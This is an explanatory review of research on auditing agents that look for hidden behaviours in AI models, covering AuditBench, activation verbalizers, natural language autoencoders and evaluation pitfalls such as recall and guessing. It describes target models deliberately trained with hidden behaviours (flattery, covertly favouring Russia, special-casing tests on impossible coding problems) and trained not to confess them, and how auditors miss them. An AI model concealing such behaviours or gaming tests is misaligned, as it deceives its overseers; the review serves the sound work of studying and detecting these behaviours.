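An auditing agent investigates another AI model, called the target. Some auditing agents look for hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, and others try to explain how the target performs a task. They question the target, and some also have tools that read its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

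An auditing agent's prompt can give it a good idea of what it is supposed to find. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor reads a target model's answers to questions about itself. The auditor's prompt says that the target "may" have a hidden behaviour and allows the auditor to answer that there is none. But it also says that a model with a hidden behaviour tends to name it repeatedly, and it tells the auditor to commit to the most likely one even if the evidence is weak. An auditor with these instructions could easily report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

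### Models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. For example, some targets always flatter the user, some give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and some subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy.

Each target model was trained to have one of 14 behaviours, using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. It was then trained not to confess, either by imitating evasive answers or with a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. The two methods at each stage give four versions of each behaviour, or 56 targets in total.

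The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. Its prompt says that the researchers have planted a specific "misaligned behavior" and lists things that don't count, such as ordinary refusals, but doesn't name the behaviour. At the end, the agent submits up to ten predictions, and it succeeds if a judge finds that any of them captures the planted behaviour. Every agent can chat with the target, and most versions have one additional tool:

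| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the target continues a raw text, outside the chat format | about 35% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches: the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches: the agent writes the start of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
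| Steering: changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs, and the tool returns all the results at once.

Agents using batched text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on targets trained on documents. Those targets had learned to predict documents about their own behaviour, so they probably reproduce those descriptions when given raw text to complete. An agent can then report the behaviour without having seen the target do it. On targets trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool did more than 2.1 percentage points better than plain chat.

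### Evidence that did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence without improving the agent's success rate, and they identified three reasons.

First, in two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never called the tool. The batched version reliably exposed certain behaviours in the document-trained targets, but agents with the ordinary version found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs.

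Agents also relied too much on evidence that somebody else had selected. Those that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. The summaries raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64 for targets that defer to users, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for targets that care strongly about animal welfare.

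Finally, agents misread what they saw. One kind of target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Another kind cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. A tool that labels patterns in the target's activations pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

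### How far guessing could go

The 35.5% in the table is the score of an agent that can chat with the target, so it isn't a no-evidence baseline. Agents with chat alone reliably found flattery and self-promotion, since the targets show both in ordinary replies. But an agent with no access could still make ten guesses, and these two behaviours are obvious ones, so finding them is weak evidence that an agent learned anything from the target.

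The problem is worse now that the list of behaviours is public. An agent that had memorised the list could submit ten of the 14 behaviours without contacting the target and succeed 71% of the time, which is more often than agents succeed with the best tool in the table.

*AuditBench* does have a useful safeguard. All the targets have the same fictional name, PRISM-4, and the agent's prompt doesn't depend on the behaviour. Replacing one target with another therefore works like a flip. An evaluator could use this to estimate the value of guessing from existing reports. Let p(i, j) be the share of reports on targets with behaviour i that name behaviour j. Then:

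Gain from the target = average of p(j, j) − average of p(i, j) over all i ≠ j

An agent that ignores the target names any given behaviour at the same rate for every target, so its gain is zero, even if its guesses often happen to be right. The estimate would be somewhat too low if the behaviours overlap, as flattery and deference may, or if the original Llama model already had some of them.

### Putting activations into words

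Some auditing tools use a second language model, called a verbalizer, to describe the audited model's activations in words. The audited model computes its activations from its input text, so the description may just restate that text, as a security report may just restate the alert that prompted it.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on questions that earlier studies had used to evaluate verbalizers. For example, the target reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Let x be the text, q the question, M₁ the target and M₂ the verbalizer. The researchers compared three ways of getting an answer a:

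- From the activations: a = M₂(h, q), where h = M₁(x)
- From the text: a = M₂(x, q)
- From a reconstruction: a = M₂(x̂, q), where x̂ = R(h)

The second is a no-evidence baseline because it uses nothing from inside the target. In the third, R is a separate model that tries to recover the text from the activations. The table gives percent accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B with LIT, a method that trains the verbalizer to read the activations for every word of the text.

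| Question | Activations | Text | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79 | 82 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from | 45 | 58 | 59 |
| Position an athlete plays | 66 | 59 | 58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84 | 76 | 76 |
| Company that makes a product | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Constellation a star is in | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 |

On average, access to the activations did not improve scores. Patchscopes, a method that needs no such training and reads the activation for a single word, averaged 38%, even though it got credit if any of its many outputs contained the answer. With a second model, Ministral, the score was 68% from the text alone and 61% with LIT.

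LIT did better than the text on the questions about athletes, possibly because training had made its answers brief and only the first 20 tokens (short pieces of text) of each answer counted.

The reconstruction shows that the activations contained enough of the text to answer the questions. The verbalizer could therefore have recovered the text and answered from its own knowledge, although the experiment can't show that it did. Since the verbalizer and the target started as copies of the same model, they would usually have the same factual knowledge.

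### Facts that only one model knows

To separate what the target knew from what the verbalizer knew, Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people. In one version, a person's country and tastes could be guessed from their name, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. In another, they shuffled these attributes among the people, and LIT's accuracy fell to 3% because the verbalizer was still guessing from the names instead of reporting what the target had learned.

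In a third version, both the people and their attributes were invented, so names were no help. The researchers then varied which of the models had trained on this kind of biography:

| Target trained on them | Verbalizer trained on them | LIT, average | Patchscopes, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 24% | 35% |
| No | Yes | 27% | 37% |

The verbalizer's performance depended on its own training. It did just as well when the target had never been trained on the biographies, so its answers can't have come from the target's knowledge.

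These results have two weaknesses. The verbalizer's biographies used at most ten values for each attribute, so guessing could account for much of the accuracy in the last two rows. A simple classifier trained to read the attributes from the activations averaged only 25% accuracy, so the activations may have contained little information about them.

### Newer verbalizers

Researchers have since tried to make verbalizers less dependent on the text and the question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) evaluates models that answer questions about activations, using tasks where the answer isn't in the input text. The question can still suggest an answer, so in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) one model reconstructs a text from the activation without seeing the question, and another answers from that text. This keeps the question from influencing the reconstruction, but the second model can still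 draw on its own knowledge.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a model's activations without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the target model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The first copy gets more reward when the reconstruction is more accurate.

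Quoting the target's input can also make the reconstruction more accurate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbatim quotation. The descriptions also contained false details about the input. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a training change that limits the growth of such errors.

More basically, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that it is right about what the activation does. Checking what the activation does requires an intervention. In one case, while Claude was writing a couplet, the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer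 to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then changed its rhyme to fit about half the time, which is evidence that the description had captured something that affects the output.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, respond most directly to Li and colleagues. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. The model received either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations while reading the text. Across 32 wordings of the prompt, the model was almost always more accurate with the descriptions, so the descriptions contained information that it couldn't report from the text.

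But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor more capable than its target may therefore gain less from the target's activations, and the text-only baseline should use the strongest auditor available.

Bazzani and Mossing also measured how much the descriptions copied from the text. The longest quotation in the standard NLA's descriptions averaged 2.8 tokens, compared with 11.2 for a version that reads 12 consecutive activations. That version's reconstructions captured about 80% of the variation in the activations, but a model that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, captured 64%. Much of a good reconstruction score can therefore come from restating the input.

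A verbalizer's failure to mention a concept isn't good evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept may be present in an activation even if the verbalizer can't put it into words.

### Predicting behaviour from the transcript

An auditor usually wants to know why a target did something, which the text may not reveal. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help with such questions. In one case, the model Gemma had to explain a function with parameters named "max" and "min", and it gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had misled it.

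They collected many such experiments and asked an agent to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the target's behaviour. One version of the agent saw only the transcript of the target's conversation. The other versions could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations: an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder (which breaks an activation down into labelled features).

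None of the tools improved the agents' predictions in tests with two targets and with agents running on models from three companies. The agents used the tools' outputs, which improved some answers and worsened others. The outputs usually included both the concept in the edit and the target's behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA's outputs included a causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit mattered.

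The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find planted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this success may not carry over to natural ones, because training a model on only one behaviour can affect how easy that behaviour is to detect.

### Recalling a published explanation

Agents that explain how a model works are often tested on cases that researchers have already studied. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 had to explain the roles of model components in six such cases. In the best-known one, a small model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had previously identified the components responsible, mostly attention heads, which move information between words. GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by comparing them with the published ones.

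When the researchers asked Claude about this case without any experiments, it listed individual heads by number with their published roles. GPT-5 also recalled parts of the study. In another case, Claude could guess a procedure close to the published one.

To find out whether the agent also used its experiments, the researchers mixed the tools' real results with shuffled ones:

result = (1 − α) × real + α × shuffled

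Accuracy barely changed until α reached about 0.7, then fell sharply. An agent working only from memory would have been unaffected, so the experiments must have mattered. The flat part is harder to interpret, because the agent may have relied on memory or may still have detected the real pattern through the noise.

The published explanations can also be wrong. One study describes an attention head as attending to the previous token. When the researchers checked this on 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this discrepancy would lose credit for a correct observation.

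They therefore propose an evaluation that doesn't need a published answer. The agent sorts the heads into groups with the same function, and the evaluator swaps parts of one head with those of another and measures how much the model's predictions change. If two heads really do the same job, swapping them should make little difference. For each head, let d₁ be its average distance from the others in its group, and d₂ its average distance from the nearest other group, where distance is the change caused by a swap. The score is:

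s = (d₂ − d₁) ÷ max(d₁, d₂)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a high average means the groups are distinct. In the Mary and John case, random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, and the published groups scored 0.21.

This method tests the groups but not the explanations, so an agent could sort the heads correctly and still misdescribe what they do. It also doesn't rule out recall, since an agent that reproduced the published groups from memory would score 0.21, well above what the actual agent achieved by experimenting. The researchers present the method as a proof of concept that leaves some of the pitfalls unsolved.

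### Targets that an auditor cannot guess

The surest way to keep an auditor from relying on recall is to use a target with a new, unpublished behaviour. If the target is already public, an evaluator can look for an auditor that has no knowledge of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 to audit one public target because it was unfamiliar with the published paper about that model. Earlier researchers had trained the target to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and it had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study.

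Auditors with an NLA could identify the cause of the behaviour without access to the training data, and some of its descriptions named the Oxford study. But the NLA began as a copy of the target, so it may have named the study from information it already had as that copy. That would still be evidence that the target had learned about the study, because the copy could only have learned about it from the target's training. It would be weaker evidence that the target represented the study internally when it gave a particular answer.

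A new behaviour can still be easy to guess, so it should combine a specific trigger with a specific response, as in the *AuditBench* targets that praise only Anthropic researchers. Agents with only chat rarely found this behaviour, while agents with batched user sampling found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the targets. Both kinds of agent used the same model and almost the same prompt, so guessing can't explain the difference.

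To measure guessing directly, an evaluator can run the same auditor with less access:

| Access | What a correct answer could come from |
|---|---|
| None | The prompt, memory or luck |
| Transcripts of the target only | The above, or the target's visible behaviour |
| Full access | Any of these, or the auditor's own questions and tools |

The auditor with no access to the target should get the same instructions as the auditor with access, including the tool descriptions, and make the same number of predictions. It also needs permission to guess, because the *AuditBench* prompt asks for quotations from the target to support each prediction.

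Some targets should have no planted behaviour, and the prompt should allow the auditor to report that it found none. Otherwise, the evaluation can't measure how often the auditor would report planted behaviour in an ordinary model.
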